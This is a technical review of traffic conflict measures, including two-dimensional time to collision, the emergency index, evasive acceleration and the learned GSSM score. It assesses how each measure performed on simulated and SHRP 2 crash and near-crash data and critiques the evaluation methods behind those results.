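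Anticipated collision time is the shortest distance between the two outlines divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking, assuming that rate stays constant. At the start of the example, the nearest points are the cars' front corners, and the result is the 3.2 s calculated above instead of the true 3.5 s, because those corners are not the parts that will touch. Cheng and colleagues (2025) illustrate a case in which anticipated collision time is only about half of two-dimensional TTC, though they acknowledge that an early estimate may sometimes be useful. The division alone also gives 3.4 s for the near miss, so the measure needs a separate check that the road users are on a collision course.

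Even with that check, anticipated collision time can be the same for a grazing contact as for a direct hit. When an automated vehicle turned right in front of a pedestrian, the value fell to 0.60 s, among the lowest 1% in the 2025 data, although their predicted outlines overlapped by only 1.4 mm. The vehicle was about to leave the zone, and the pedestrian was preparing to walk behind it.

### How much would have to change

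The emergency index takes the size of the predicted overlap into account. It starts from the interaction depth, the amount by which the two outlines would intrude on each other if nobody reacted:

interaction depth = d_A + d_B − D.

Here D is the distance by which the two centers would pass each other, measured at right angles to the relative motion, and d_A and d_B are how far each vehicle's corners extend from its center in that direction. In the collision example, d_A is 2.34 m, d_B is 2.58 m and D is 3.67 m, so the depth is 1.25 m. In the near miss, the depth is −1.7 m, and a negative depth means the vehicles will not touch.

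The index divides the depth by the time available for an evasive maneuver. The original version estimates that time from the vehicles' centers, while the modified version uses two-dimensional TTC. In the example, the modified version gives 1.25 / 3.5 = 0.36 m/s. If neither driver reacts, the depth stays the same as the available time shrinks, and the index reaches 1.25 m/s one second before contact. That value would be in the top tenth of the peak values in the 2025 data.

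The modified index also tracks changes in behavior better than anticipated collision time does. In one conflict, an oncoming driver accelerated to pass ahead of an automated vehicle turning left, then changed their mind and slowed down. The index rose and fell with those decisions, while anticipated collision time dropped steadily from 2.2 s to 0.75 s. But Cheng and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the measures disagreed, then judged the measures by how well they fit the events in each case. They acknowledge that the index still needs testing against accidents.

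The index can fail to register a very close pass. If the other car in the example travels at 7.5 m/s, the cars miss each other by 0.03 s. The depth is −0.2 m, so the index registers no conflict, although the pass would badly frighten anyone in either car. The formula allows a safety margin around each vehicle, and a margin of half a meter would make the depth positive, but the 2025 comparison used a margin of zero.

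The 2026 paper replaces the ratio with evasive acceleration, the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would keep the vehicles' outlines from overlapping. In the collision example, it rises tenfold, from 0.19 m/s² at the start to almost 2 m/s² one second before contact, while two-dimensional TTC falls from 3.5 s to 1 s. In a real side-on crash in Hunan, China, it rose from 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 s before impact to 32 m/s² at 0.1 s, far more than an ordinary car can achieve. Evasive acceleration also separated reconstructed crashes from ordinary conflicts better than the other measures.

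Evasive acceleration is shared between the two road users, and the formula does not specify who has to provide it. The smallest acceleration that avoids the collision may require the other driver to cooperate, or may send a vehicle into a wall. Like required deceleration, evasive acceleration also leaves out reaction time.

The table gives the value of each measure at the start of the example, except for PET, which an analyst would measure afterwards.

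| Measure | Calculation | Assumed motion | Other car at 8 m/s (collision) | Other car at 7 m/s (miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | Second entry minus first exit | None | Undefined | 0.3 s |
| Time advantage | Predicted second entry minus predicted first exit | Constant speeds and paths | 0 s | 0.3 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Time until the outlines overlap | Constant speeds and headings | 3.5 s | Infinite |
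| Anticipated collision time | Shortest distance divided by its rate of shrinking | Constant closing rate | 3.2 s | 3.4 s, or infinite with a collision check |
| Modified emergency index | Interaction depth divided by two-dimensional TTC | Constant speeds and headings | 0.36 m/s | No conflict |
| Evasive acceleration | Smallest relative acceleration that prevents overlap | Present motion continues | 0.19 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

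### Merging

A report from the U.S. Department of Transportation distinguishes crossing flows, which conflict at a point, from merging flows, which conflict along a line. Two cars that merge continue in the same lane, so they can still collide after the first has cleared the merge point. Suppose a car merges at 8 m/s and its rear clears the point one second before the ego vehicle arrives. PET is 1 s whatever the ego vehicle's speed. If the ego vehicle is also travelling at 8 m/s, it follows at a steady 8 m, but at 15 m/s it will hit the other car 1.1 s after reaching the merge point unless one of them reacts. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) treats PET as a measure for angled and crossing conflicts that is less valid when one car follows another.

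Turning vehicles also break the assumption of constant heading. If a car follows a curve of 10 m radius at 5 m/s, a straight-line forecast of its position is off by nearly 5 m after two seconds. That is about a car's length, so the forecast can easily predict a collision that will not happen or miss one that will.

### Trucks with trailers

For two cars, mistaking a side contact for a rear-end one hardly changes the predicted time of contact, because a car is only about 3 m longer than it is wide. A tractor with a semitrailer can be well over 10 m longer than it is wide, and its two units can point in different directions. Behera and colleagues therefore calculate two-dimensional TTC for the tractor first. They then move the semitrailer along behind the tractor in small steps, allowing for the hinge, and check whether it touches the car before the tractor does. They take the earlier of the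 two contact times as the result. One version of the method assumes constant speeds, and another assumes constant accelerations.

Both new measures were tested in CARLA on 30 simulated collisions in which a truck cut in front of a car, half of them sideswipes and half rear-end collisions. All the two-dimensional measures predicted every collision, including the original formula, which Behera and colleagues had adapted to handle the truck's two units separately. The original formula correctly classified only 7 of the 15 sideswipes, while the new measures correctly classified 14. Distinguishing sideswipes from rear-end collisions would help a warning system direct the driver's attention to the right part of the truck.

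The new measures were also better at timing sideswipes. Their mean error 1.38 s before contact was 10% with constant speeds and 12% with constant accelerations, compared with 32% for the original formula. The error fell by about 20 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds, though Behera and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 20%. For rear-end collisions, the original formula was slightly better, with an error of 5% against about 6%.

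The timing was much less reliable 2 s before a sideswipe. With constant speeds, the middle half of the forecasts spread over 1.3 to 3.1 s, depending on the trailer. There were only five sideswipes for each trailer length. One late lane change led to a forecast of 5 s or more when 2 s remained. The simulator also supplied exact positions and dimensions, which a real truck would have to estimate.

Sideswipes also happen in bends when a semitrailer cuts across the inside of the curve into the next lane. In a simulated roundabout, one-dimensional TTC predicted no collision. The new measures predicted the sideswipe but gave a collision time that was slightly too early, while the original two-dimensional formula gave one that was too late.

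### Pedestrians and cyclists

A pedestrian can stop or turn within a step, so a forecast that assumes steady motion becomes outdated much faster than for a car. Someone walking along the pavement 2 m from the ego vehicle's path has an infinite TTC, but could turn and enter the path in 0.7 s at 2.8 m/s.

In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) calculate the area a pedestrian could reach. It is roughly a circle, shifted slightly forward because people seldom turn around, and they assume a speed of 2.8 m/s to set its size. A pedestrian counts as critical if this area overlaps the area the vehicle could reach. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the vehicle's braking distance also counts as critical.

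On simulated traffic, TTC had a precision of 0.99 for critical pedestrians but a recall of 0.03. The new measure had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.45. Critical pedestrians include those who could have crossed the vehicle's path, so TTC's low recall does not mean that it missed 97% of collisions. One of the two kinds of label in the data uses a circle of reachable positions, much as the new measure does, so the comparison favors the new measure.

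The reachable area is a poor trigger for braking because over two seconds it extends 5.6 m around each pedestrian, which would make almost everyone on the pavement of a shopping street critical. It does suit Gamerdinger and colleagues' purpose of deciding which people a perception system must not overlook.

The area a cyclist could reach needs a different shape because cyclists cannot turn on the spot. For the labels, Gamerdinger and colleagues assume that a cyclist can steer up to 22.5 degrees either way. At 5 m/s, a cyclist steering at that limit would be 3.8 m to the side after two seconds, or about one lane over.

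Pedestrians adjust their pace to approaching cars, so the recent history of TTC can help to predict where they will walk, even though TTC itself is a poor forecast for them. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) trained a neural network to predict pedestrians' paths 2.4 s ahead at one German junction. Giving it the TTC history and the locations of the crossings reduced the average error only from 19.0 to 18.4 cm, but a third fewer predicted positions were more than 1 m off. The gain may not carry over to other junctions.

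### Combining measures

TTC works best when one vehicle is following another, the situation it was designed for. It is much less valid at junctions, where it is often infinite until just before contact. In earlier tests, Gamerdinger and colleagues also found that such measures depend heavily on the scenario and do not generalize well.

The usual remedy is to choose measures that suit the encounter and combine them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) recommends this for systems that act on these measures, citing a review in which Westhofen and colleagues (2023) stress that no single measure covers everything relevant to an intervention. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis report a similar shift in pedestrian research in *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*. One scheme they list counts an encounter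 as high-risk if PET is at most 1.5 s and the car is travelling at 48 km/h or more, and as safe if PET is at least 5 s and the speed is at most 16 km/h. Adding speed makes sense because a pedestrian who steps out behind a car moving at walking pace is in little danger.

Combining measures also means combining their thresholds, which, like TTC thresholds, vary with location and traffic. Orfanou and colleagues found thresholds for pedestrian conflicts ranging from 1 to 3 s for PET and from 2 to 10 s for time advantage.

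Recall and the false-alarm rate also depend on how a system combines the measures. If three measures each have a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent, a system that warns when any of them crosses its threshold has a recall of 0.99 but a false-alarm rate of 14%. A system that warns only when all three cross their thresholds has almost no false alarms, but its recall is 0.51. Real errors overlap because the measures use the same tracked positions and speeds, so combining them would change both rates less than this.

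## Forecasts learned from driving data

Every measure so far assumes something about what the drivers will do next. A model can instead use the same speeds, accelerations and distances but learn from recordings what usually happens next. One approach, supervised learning, fits a model to examples with labels such as "crash" or "safe". The other learns from ordinary driving alone how much space road users normally leave each other, and flags moments when the space is unusually small.

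### Learning from labeled events

For *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (Peng, Sotelo and colleagues, 2020), 51 people drove an instrumented car around Wuhan, China, for about 266 hours. The car recorded an event whenever it decelerated at 1.5 m/s² or more, or its time to collision (TTC) fell below 3 s, and reviewers deleted the harmless events. Only one event was a crash, so the team trained its model to forecast the driver's braking instead of crashes, and counted braking harder than 2 m/s² as risky.

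The model is a table of if-then rules. Peng and colleagues first sorted each input into levels, for example splitting time to collision (TTC) at 2 s and 5 s. An algorithm then removed the inputs the rules didn't need, including the driver's age and gender. Five remained: speed, TTC in the car's own lane, TTC in the neighboring lane, how slippery the road was, and whether the driver was accelerating, slowing, steering or holding steady. When a new situation matches none of the rules, the model uses the most similar rule.

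The model predicted 91.7% of the risky braking half a second ahead and gave false alarms in 3.3% of the safe cases. A plain time-to-collision (TTC) threshold predicted 71.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.3%. One second ahead, the model predicted 90.0%, while the TTC threshold predicted 61.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

Two recorded events show where the advantage comes from. Both fall in the lowest TTC level, so only the driver's actions distinguish them. In one, TTC was 1.2 s, but the driver was already slowing and needed only 2.6 m/s² of braking. In the other, TTC was 0.92 s and the driver had been accelerating, so the braking that followed reached 5.1 m/s².

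Those actions also make the task easier, since braking is easy to forecast half a second ahead when the driver's foot is already on the brake. The forecast would matter most for a driver who has noticed nothing, but that driver's pedals give no sign of danger. The risky class also starts at 2 m/s², which is ordinary braking. The test was small too. The paper describes a test set of 50 samples, but all the percentages are whole sixtieths, which suggests 60 risky and 60 safe cases. If so, the one-second result is 54 cases against 37, which is a clear gap, but the data come from one car in one city.

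In *Crash and Near-Crash Prediction from Vehicle Kinematics Data*, Osman, Hajij and colleagues (2018) used far more data, from SHRP 2. Their inputs were the ego vehicle's speed, forward and sideways acceleration, yaw rate and pedal position, but not gap or closing speed. Expecting a vehicle's motion to become turbulent before a crash or near-crash, they compared several standard prediction algorithms. The best ones were about 90% accurate one second ahead, using four seconds of data.

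If the model's 90% accuracy applies to dangerous and safe windows alike, and one window in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 0.9% of its warnings are right. The model would also miss inattentive drivers, whose cars show no turbulence before the impact.

### Too few crashes to train on

*Driving Risk Assessment Based on High-frequency, High-resolution Telematics Data* (Guo, Qian and Shi, 2022) estimates that an average American driver has one police-reportable crash every 30 years and a fatal one every 5,000 years. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 crashes in the SHRP 2 driving study lasted ten seconds, together they would fill less than six of the study's more than a million hours. A model that always answered "safe" would be right more than 99.999% of the time, and ordinary training pushes a model toward that answer.

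The usual remedy is to make errors on crashes count more during training. If training penalizes a missed crash as heavily as 1,000 false alarms, the model will raise many more alarms, and Guo and colleagues warn that this lowers precision. They therefore used the weighting only in the first of two stages, to train a neural network that turns the raw signals into a compact description of short patterns, such as a spike in deceleration, and the order in which they occur. A second model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then sorts the descriptions into crashes, near-crashes and normal driving. This worked significantly better than letting the network do the sorting.

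Researchers also train models on near-crashes, which are several times as common as crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes as a practical alternative for studying crash risk in naturalistic data. Adding them changes what a model learns, though, because a model trained mostly on near-crashes can score well by recognizing hard braking.

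Another way around the shortage is to label the data with a formula. Luo and colleagues, who combine a learned safety time with a physical one, call a moment critical if there is a collision or if either road user brakes or swerves harder than in 95% of moments of the same type in the same data set. This gives plenty of examples, but about 5% of moments are critical in any data set, however calm the traffic. In quiet suburban driving, someone braking normally for a junction could be labelled critical.

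### When the input already contains the crash

A more serious problem is label leakage, in which the input includes information that would not yet exist when the forecast is needed. A window of data that runs up to or past the impact contains the jolt, so a model trained on such windows learns to detect crashes rather than predict them. Detection is useful for calling an ambulance or searching old recordings, as with the video models that Shi and colleagues trained on clips including the outcome. Guo and colleagues intend their model for both prediction and detection, and call it a crash prediction model in some places and a crash detection model in others. They note that crashes and near-crashes show up in a vehicle's motion because they involve an impact or an evasive maneuver, but both of these come too late for a warning.

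Shevtekar, Maurya and colleagues (2026, *MotoSafety*) had 51 men ride a motorcycle simulator through a 4.8 km urban scenario three times, with different amounts of time pressure. They cut the data into 129,209 windows of 0.96 s, each starting 0.48 s after the last, and labeled each window by whether a collision occurred in it. Their neural network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.993 and 95.0% accuracy, compared with 79% for always answering "no collision".

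About 21% of the windows carried the collision label. An average ride lasted a little under seven minutes, so about 85 seconds of it counted as collision. At most two overlapping windows can contain the first moment of contact, so first contacts could account for all the collision windows only if riders crashed almost 90 times per ride. Most of these windows must instead show the impact, the slide and the aftermath. Shevtekar and colleagues removed the inputs that record collisions directly but kept the motorcycle's speed and angle, which make a motorcycle lying on its side easy to recognize. They therefore call the task "same-window collision risk detection" and say it does not measure how far ahead a collision can be foreseen.

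Position on the route was also among the 64 inputs. Since every rider faced the same scenario, the network could have learned where people tend to crash, which would not help on another road. The study did avoid a common leak by keeping each rider's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, half-overlapping windows from one ride could have ended up in both sets, and memorization would have raised the test score.

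Shevtekar and colleagues also describe what a real forecasting test would need. The researcher deletes every window that overlaps a collision, then labels each remaining window by whether a collision begins within a fixed time after the window ends. If that time is 2 s and contact happens at 10.0 s, a window ending at 8.5 s is positive, one ending at 7.5 s is negative, and one ending at 10.3 s is deleted. Near-crashes have no impact to exclude, so they need a stricter rule. The data should be cut off when someone starts to brake or swerve, since a warning after that point gives the driver no new information. Few published accuracy figures come with enough detail to check whether these rules were followed.

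### Ranking moments instead of labeling them

A crash recording usually has one label for the whole event, so a moment five seconds before impact gets the same label as the impact. A model trained on such labels has no information about when the danger rose. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with comparisons between moments. It is often easy to tell which of two moments is more dangerous, even when it is hard to say whether one has a 3% or a 6% chance of ending in a crash.

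They take the pairs from three places. Within a dangerous event, a moment closer to the end is worse than an earlier one. A moment from a dangerous event is worse than one from a normal drive. And physics can settle the order between a recorded moment and an altered copy of it. The model gives each moment a risk score R, and the probability that the first of two moments is the worse one is

1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

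Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88 that the first moment is worse. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct order, which is 0.13 if the first moment was worse and 2.13 if the second was. Over many pairs, this pushes the scores into the right order.

On the 100-Car and SHRP 2 data, the method gave earlier and more precise warnings than representative surrogate measures. Comparisons within an event need care because, in a near-crash, the danger increases only until the driver reacts and then falls. The scores rank moments by danger but do not give a probability of collision.

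### Learning what normal spacing looks like

The second approach uses no crash data. In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) treat a conflict as an extreme case of a normal encounter. Road users generally keep a distance that feels comfortable, and they feel more at risk as others come closer. A distance much smaller than people normally keep in the same circumstances is therefore a sign of danger. The researchers estimated these normal distances for their unified conflict metric from lane changes on German motorways.

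Time to collision (TTC) is a special case of the same scheme in which the minimum distance depends only on the closing speed. A TTC threshold of 3 s means a minimum distance of 3 s times the closing speed, or 24 m at 8 m/s. The learned version does not fix that proportion in advance, and it can take other circumstances into account.

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, developed the metric into the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which covers encounters from any direction. It describes each moment by the spacing s, the distance between two road users, and the context X, which is everything else. In the basic version, X includes only how the two are moving. Larger versions can add weather, lighting and road surface.

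X includes the direction of the other road user, measured against the line of relative motion, because distance alone cannot distinguish a collision from a miss. In the junction example, the two cars' centers start 46 m apart whether the other car travels at 8 m/s and hits the ego vehicle or travels at 7 m/s and passes behind it. The direction is 4.6 degrees off the line in the collision and 8.2 degrees off in the miss.

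A neural network then estimates the distribution of spacings that people keep in context X. Jiao and colleagues assume that it is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the spacing follows a bell curve, because earlier studies found that this describes gaps between road users well. The network only has to produce two numbers for each context, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of ln s. Training adjusts it to reduce

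½ × [ln 2π + ln σ² + (ln s − μ)² / σ²] + ln s,

averaged over the recorded moments. The squared term is large when the actual spacing is far from what the network expected, and the ln σ² term stops the network from escaping that penalty by claiming that any spacing is normal. An additional term keeps the estimates similar for similar encounters. None of this requires anyone to label a crash.

### From a spacing to a score

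Let Pr(S > s | X) be the share of normal spacings in context X that are larger than the one observed. If n encounters happen independently in the same context, the chance that all n have a larger spacing is Pr(S > s | X)ⁿ. This is the extreme-value step. GSSM finds the n at which that chance is exactly one half and takes its logarithm to base 10:

score = log₁₀ [ ln 0.5 / ln Pr(S > s | X) ].

If the spacing is smaller than 99% of normal ones, it has an even chance of being the smallest in n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 encounters, which gives a score of log₁₀ 69 ≈ 1.84. The chance falls as n grows, so n is the upper limit on the number of encounters for which the chance exceeds one half. Jiao and colleagues describe n as the smallest such number, but the formula is the same.

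The table works this through for an invented context with a median spacing of 30 m and σ = 0.5.

| Spacing | Share of normal spacings that are larger | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 28% | 0.55 | −0.26 |
| 30 m | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 16 m | 90% | 6.3 | 0.80 |
| 9.4 m | 99% | 69 | 1.84 |
| 6.4 m | 99.9% | 693 | 2.84 |
| 4.7 m | 99.99% | 6,931 | 3.84 |

The score rises by about 1 each time the spacing becomes ten times as rare. Because the score depends only on the percentile, it ranks moments by danger in the same order, and the extreme-value step has no effect on ROC-AUC. The step makes the scale easier to read by spreading out the interesting cases, which would otherwise all fall between 99% and 100%. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes another use of extreme value theory, in which traffic engineers extrapolate from near misses to the probability of a crash.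 GSSM's n counts normal encounters, so a score of 3 does not mean one crash in 1,000.

High scores depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the network estimated σ as 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the context above, the score would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 at 16 m, but from 2.8 to 4.1 at 6.4 m. Very small spacings are rare in ordinary driving, so the data do little to correct such an error. Still, GSSM outperformed existing measures on 2,591 recorded crashes and near-crashes, which suggests the assumed shape is not badly wrong for such events.

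### Testing the two assumptions

GSSM assumes that, in the same context, a smaller spacing always means a higher risk of collision, and that dangerous encounters develop from normal ones.

The geometry of a junction supports the first assumption. A car that is 46 m away and 8.2 degrees off the line of relative motion will miss the ego vehicle, with the centers passing 6.6 m apart. At the same angle but only 20 m away, the centers would pass 2.9 m apart and the cars would collide. The assumption is harder to defend when one car follows another. In the tailgating example, cars that start 10 m apart touch at a closing speed of 6 m/s. Cars that start 1 m apart touch at only 3.5 m/s, while the driver behind is still reacting. A collision is therefore more likely at the smaller gap, but milder. The assumption still holds because Jiao and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a collision and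 treat every collision as one to avoid, but a high score is not a forecast of injury.

The second assumption fits most rear-end conflicts, where one car follows another normally, the car ahead brakes, and the spacing shrinks through the whole range from ordinary to extreme. It fits much less well when a driver keeps a normal distance from everyone but does not see a red light. Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a junction at 15 m/s and another car is crossing on green at 10 m/s. In ordinary recordings, pairs of cars often approach junctions like this and one of them stops, so the spacing is not unusual until late in the approach.

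If the normal median distance between two cars moving like this were 60 m, with σ = 0.5, the score would reach 1.84 when they were 19 m apart, about a second before contact. The driver needs 29 m to stop after a one-second reaction, which is almost two seconds of travel. Adding the color of the traffic light to X might not solve this, because drivers in ordinary data rarely run a red light at full speed close to another car. The network would have almost no examples to learn the normal spacing from.

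GSSM measures how unusual the spacing is for the context, but not how unusual the context is. It compares a car travelling at 40 m/s in fog with other cars travelling at that speed in fog, so a typical spacing scores zero even if all of those cars are driving dangerously.

Li and colleagues make a related objection to all methods of this kind, including ones that flag unlikely states or large errors in a predictor trained on normal driving. They point out that a rare situation can be safe and a common one dangerous. A driver who creeps between two parked cars with a hand's width on either side is in a rare position but almost no danger. On a crowded motorway where half the drivers leave less than 15 m at 30 m/s, a 15 m gap scores zero, although the headway is only half a second. A learned measure therefore reflects the habits of the drivers in its training data and, like TTC, needs to be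 combined with a headway rule.

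## How well warnings carry over between kinds of encounter

A threshold or trained model that works on one set of recordings can fail on another because the encounters, the place and sensors, or the drivers are different. A time to collision (TTC) threshold tuned on car-following may be useless when a car crosses from the side. A model trained on drone footage of German motorways may perform poorly on radar data from an American suburb. Even on the same road with the same sensors, a warning that suits one driver can come too late for another. Most tests change several of these factors at once, so it is often hard to tell which one caused a failure.

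### A test on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes

The most detailed evidence on encounter types comes from a test of the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which scores how unusually small a spacing is for its context. Jiao and colleagues used SHRP 2 recordings to compare it with four formulas for crossing and merging paths: two-dimensional TTC, anticipated collision time, time advantage and the emergency index.

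The researchers started with 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes, and could reconstruct the paths of the ego vehicle and at least one other road user in 6,664 of them. They then removed events in which the radar tracked no object for more than 5 s, the danger came from behind, or the obstacle had no clear shape, such as roadside pavement, which left 4,875 events. They could identify the road user in conflict with the ego vehicle in 2,591 of these (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes).

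Each recording covers at least 20 s before the impact, or before the closest approach in a near-crash, so the same drive can supply both dangerous and safe examples. The danger period starts at the annotated beginning of the event or 4.5 s before impact, whichever is earlier, and ends no later than 0.5 s after impact. A safe period involves a different road user. It starts 1.5 s after the radar first detects that road user, lasts 2 to 5 s, and ends at least 3 s before the event begins. There were 3,777 safe periods. A warning had to last at least half a second in the danger period to count as correct, and a warning in a safe period counted as a false alarm.

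| Measure | PR-AUC | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Median warning time | Correct warnings at least 1.5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 2.6 s | 82% |
| Emergency index | 0.842 | 0.706 | 0.539 | 2.3 s | 75% |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 2.8 s | 77% |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.818 | 0.865 | 0.674 | 2.8 s | 86% |
| Time advantage | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.640 | 1.7 s | 61% |

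Random guessing would get a PR-AUC of about 0.41, because 2,591 of the 6,368 periods were dangerous. GSSM has the highest score, but its lead depends on how many events the system has to catch. At 80% recall, the false alarm rate in safe periods, calculated from precision, is about 7% for GSSM and 9% for two-dimensional TTC. At 90% recall, the rates are 14% and 30%. The emergency index has the second-highest PR-AUC but would raise a false alarm in almost a quarter of the safe periods at 80% recall. Its score comes mostly from strict thresholds, which catch only the most obvious events.

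None of these precision figures would hold on the road. If one period in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1.1% of GSSM's warnings at 80% recall would be correct. The safe periods were also easier than ordinary driving, because Jiao and colleagues excluded any in which the other road user braked harder than 1.5 m/s². Many cars brake harder than that for a traffic light, and they are a likely source of false alarms.

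The warning times are longer than the 1 to 1.3 s that people need to respond, but some warnings may still have come after the driver reacted, because 96% of the events were near-crashes, in which the warning time is measured to the closest approach. In the running example, the ego driver brakes at 3 m/s² with 16 m left and reaches the closest approach 2.7 s later. A warning 2.6 s before the closest approach would therefore sound just after the driver had started to brake. The annotations include the moment of the driver's reaction, and measuring warning times back from that moment would have shown how often the warning came before the driver reacted.

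### Results by type of encounter

Rear-end conflicts made up 1,787 of the 2,591 events (69%), so they dominate the overall scores. Jiao and colleagues also scored each type separately, and the table below gives the PR-AUC. They used a different version of GSSM for these scores. The version in the table above was trained on German lane changes and used only the motion at one instant. The version below was trained on safe driving in SHRP 2 itself, and also used weather, lighting, road surface, traffic density and the previous 2.5 s of motion.

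| Encounter | Events | GSSM | Emergency index | Anticipated collision time | Two-dimensional TTC | Time advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| Adjacent lane | 611 | 0.771 | 0.636 | 0.685 | 0.698 | 0.588 |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.735 | 0.678 | 0.714 |
| Merging | 29 | 0.865 | 0.777 | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.678 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 0.851 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.705 |

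In rear-end conflicts, three of the four formulas matched or beat GSSM, which is not surprising because closing speed and gap contain most of the relevant information when one car follows another. At 90% recall, the level a warning system would need, GSSM still had the highest precision, 0.930 against 0.906 for two-dimensional TTC and 0.812 for the emergency index. It must therefore have done worse at stricter thresholds, perhaps because a few safe periods had extreme scores. GSSM is the better choice here for catching nine conflicts in ten, though its gain over two-dimensional TTC is modest.

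The formulas do much worse when the other road user is not straight ahead. The next table gives the precision each measure reached while detecting at least 80% of the events.

| Encounter | GSSM | Emergency index | Anticipated collision time | Two-dimensional TTC | Time advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.881 | 0.932 | 0.798 |
| Adjacent lane | 0.702 | 0.451 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.512 |
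| Crossing or turning | 0.755 | Recall not reached | 0.792 | Recall not reached | 0.731 |
| Merging | 0.828 | 0.553 | 0.758 | Recall not reached | 0.522 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 0.800 | Recall not reached | 0.758 | Recall not reached | 0.714 |

No threshold let two-dimensional TTC catch 80% of the crossing or turning conflicts, probably because it is infinite unless the two outlines will overlap at the present speeds and headings. A turning car or a small error in the measured sideways speed can easily make it infinite, and then no threshold triggers a warning. The emergency index also needs a predicted overlap, and it failed in the same way in crossings and with pedestrians. Anticipated collision time can stay finite for a near miss. This can cause false alarms when the cars will pass safely, but it helps in these conflicts, and anticipated collision time had higher precision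 in crossings than GSSM.

The smaller groups are too small to rank the measures reliably. With 29 merging events, each one changes recall by more than three percentage points. For pedestrians, cyclists and animals, a precision of 0.800 at 90% recall means catching 28 of the 31 events with 7 false alarms. Together with the reported false-alarm figures, this implies that the group had only about 13 safe periods. Random guessing would then get a PR-AUC of about 0.70, as three of the four formulas did. GSSM did better than chance, but it raised false alarms in about half the safe periods when catching those 28 events.

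Small groups also make GSSM's long warning times misleading. The median was 4.9 s in crossings and 5.9 s for pedestrians, cyclists and animals, compared with 2.5 s in rear-end conflicts. A measure that gives an alarm most of the time has a long warning time by default, because Jiao and colleagues measure warning time back to the last switch from safe to unsafe.

Jiao and colleagues drew a separate curve for each kind of encounter and measured precision where recall reached 80%, so each kind had its own threshold. A car on the road would need either one threshold for everything or a reliable way to tell which kind of encounter it is in. The pooled comparison uses a single threshold, and there the emergency index drops from 0.911 on rear-end events to 0.842, and two-dimensional TTC drops from 0.869 to 0.818.

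The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 with the same main figures, a PR-AUC of 0.9 and a median warning time of 2.6 s. In the abstract, Jiao and colleagues conclude that GSSM is consistently more accurate and timely than existing measures across rear-end, merging and turning encounters. The tables in the December 2025 revision support a weaker claim. GSSM had the best balance at high recall, but it did not have the highest PR-AUC in rear-end conflicts, and anticipated collision time gave earlier warnings than GSSM in adjacent-lane, crossing and merging conflicts.

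### Choosing the dangerous road user by vote

SHRP 2 does not record which of the objects on the radar the driver nearly hit, so Jiao and colleagues used the measures under test to identify it. For each measure, they counted a vote for the road user with the highest average risk during the danger period, and discarded the vote if the risk had not been lower beforehand. They kept an event only if one road user got more than a third of the votes and fewer than a third went against it.

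The vote removed 2,284 of the 4,875 events, including 172 of the 282 crashes, because the measures could not recognize them or gave conflicting results. If all 2,284 counted as misses, a recall of 90% would fall to 48%. That is too harsh, because the radar may never have detected the right road user in some of these events, but the true recall could be well below 90%.

The vote may also have favored GSSM. At least eight trained versions of it took part, against four formulas, so the GSSM versions could outvote three of the formulas when they agreed. Having people identify the road user from the video in even a few hundred events would have shown whether this mattered, though Jiao and colleagues used the written description of an event to check doubtful cases.

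The forward-facing radar also limits the results. The data include no rear-end crashes in which the ego vehicle was struck from behind, and cars approaching from the side appear late or not at all. Only 6% of the original crashes reached the final test, against 36% of the near-crashes. Because only 110 of the 2,591 events were crashes, a measure could miss every crash and still have a recall of almost 96%. The scores therefore mainly reflect how well the measures recognize near-crashes.

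### Which inputs mattered

Jiao and colleagues trained several versions of GSSM on the same safe driving data, adding inputs step by step. Adding weather, lighting, road surface and traffic density generally improved both accuracy and warning time. Adding the previous 2.5 s of motion improved both again, warning time more than accuracy.

The ego vehicle's acceleration added almost nothing, improving only the PR-AUC and only when the motion history was also included. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the history already contains the same information and that the acceleration signal is noisy. Another reason is that the ego vehicle usually slows because its driver has already seen the danger.

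None of the versions had the other road user's acceleration as a direct input, so this result does not cover it. The motion history includes the other road user's speed at every tenth of a second, so the network could detect that the vehicle ahead had begun to brake. That may be why the history helped most with early warning.

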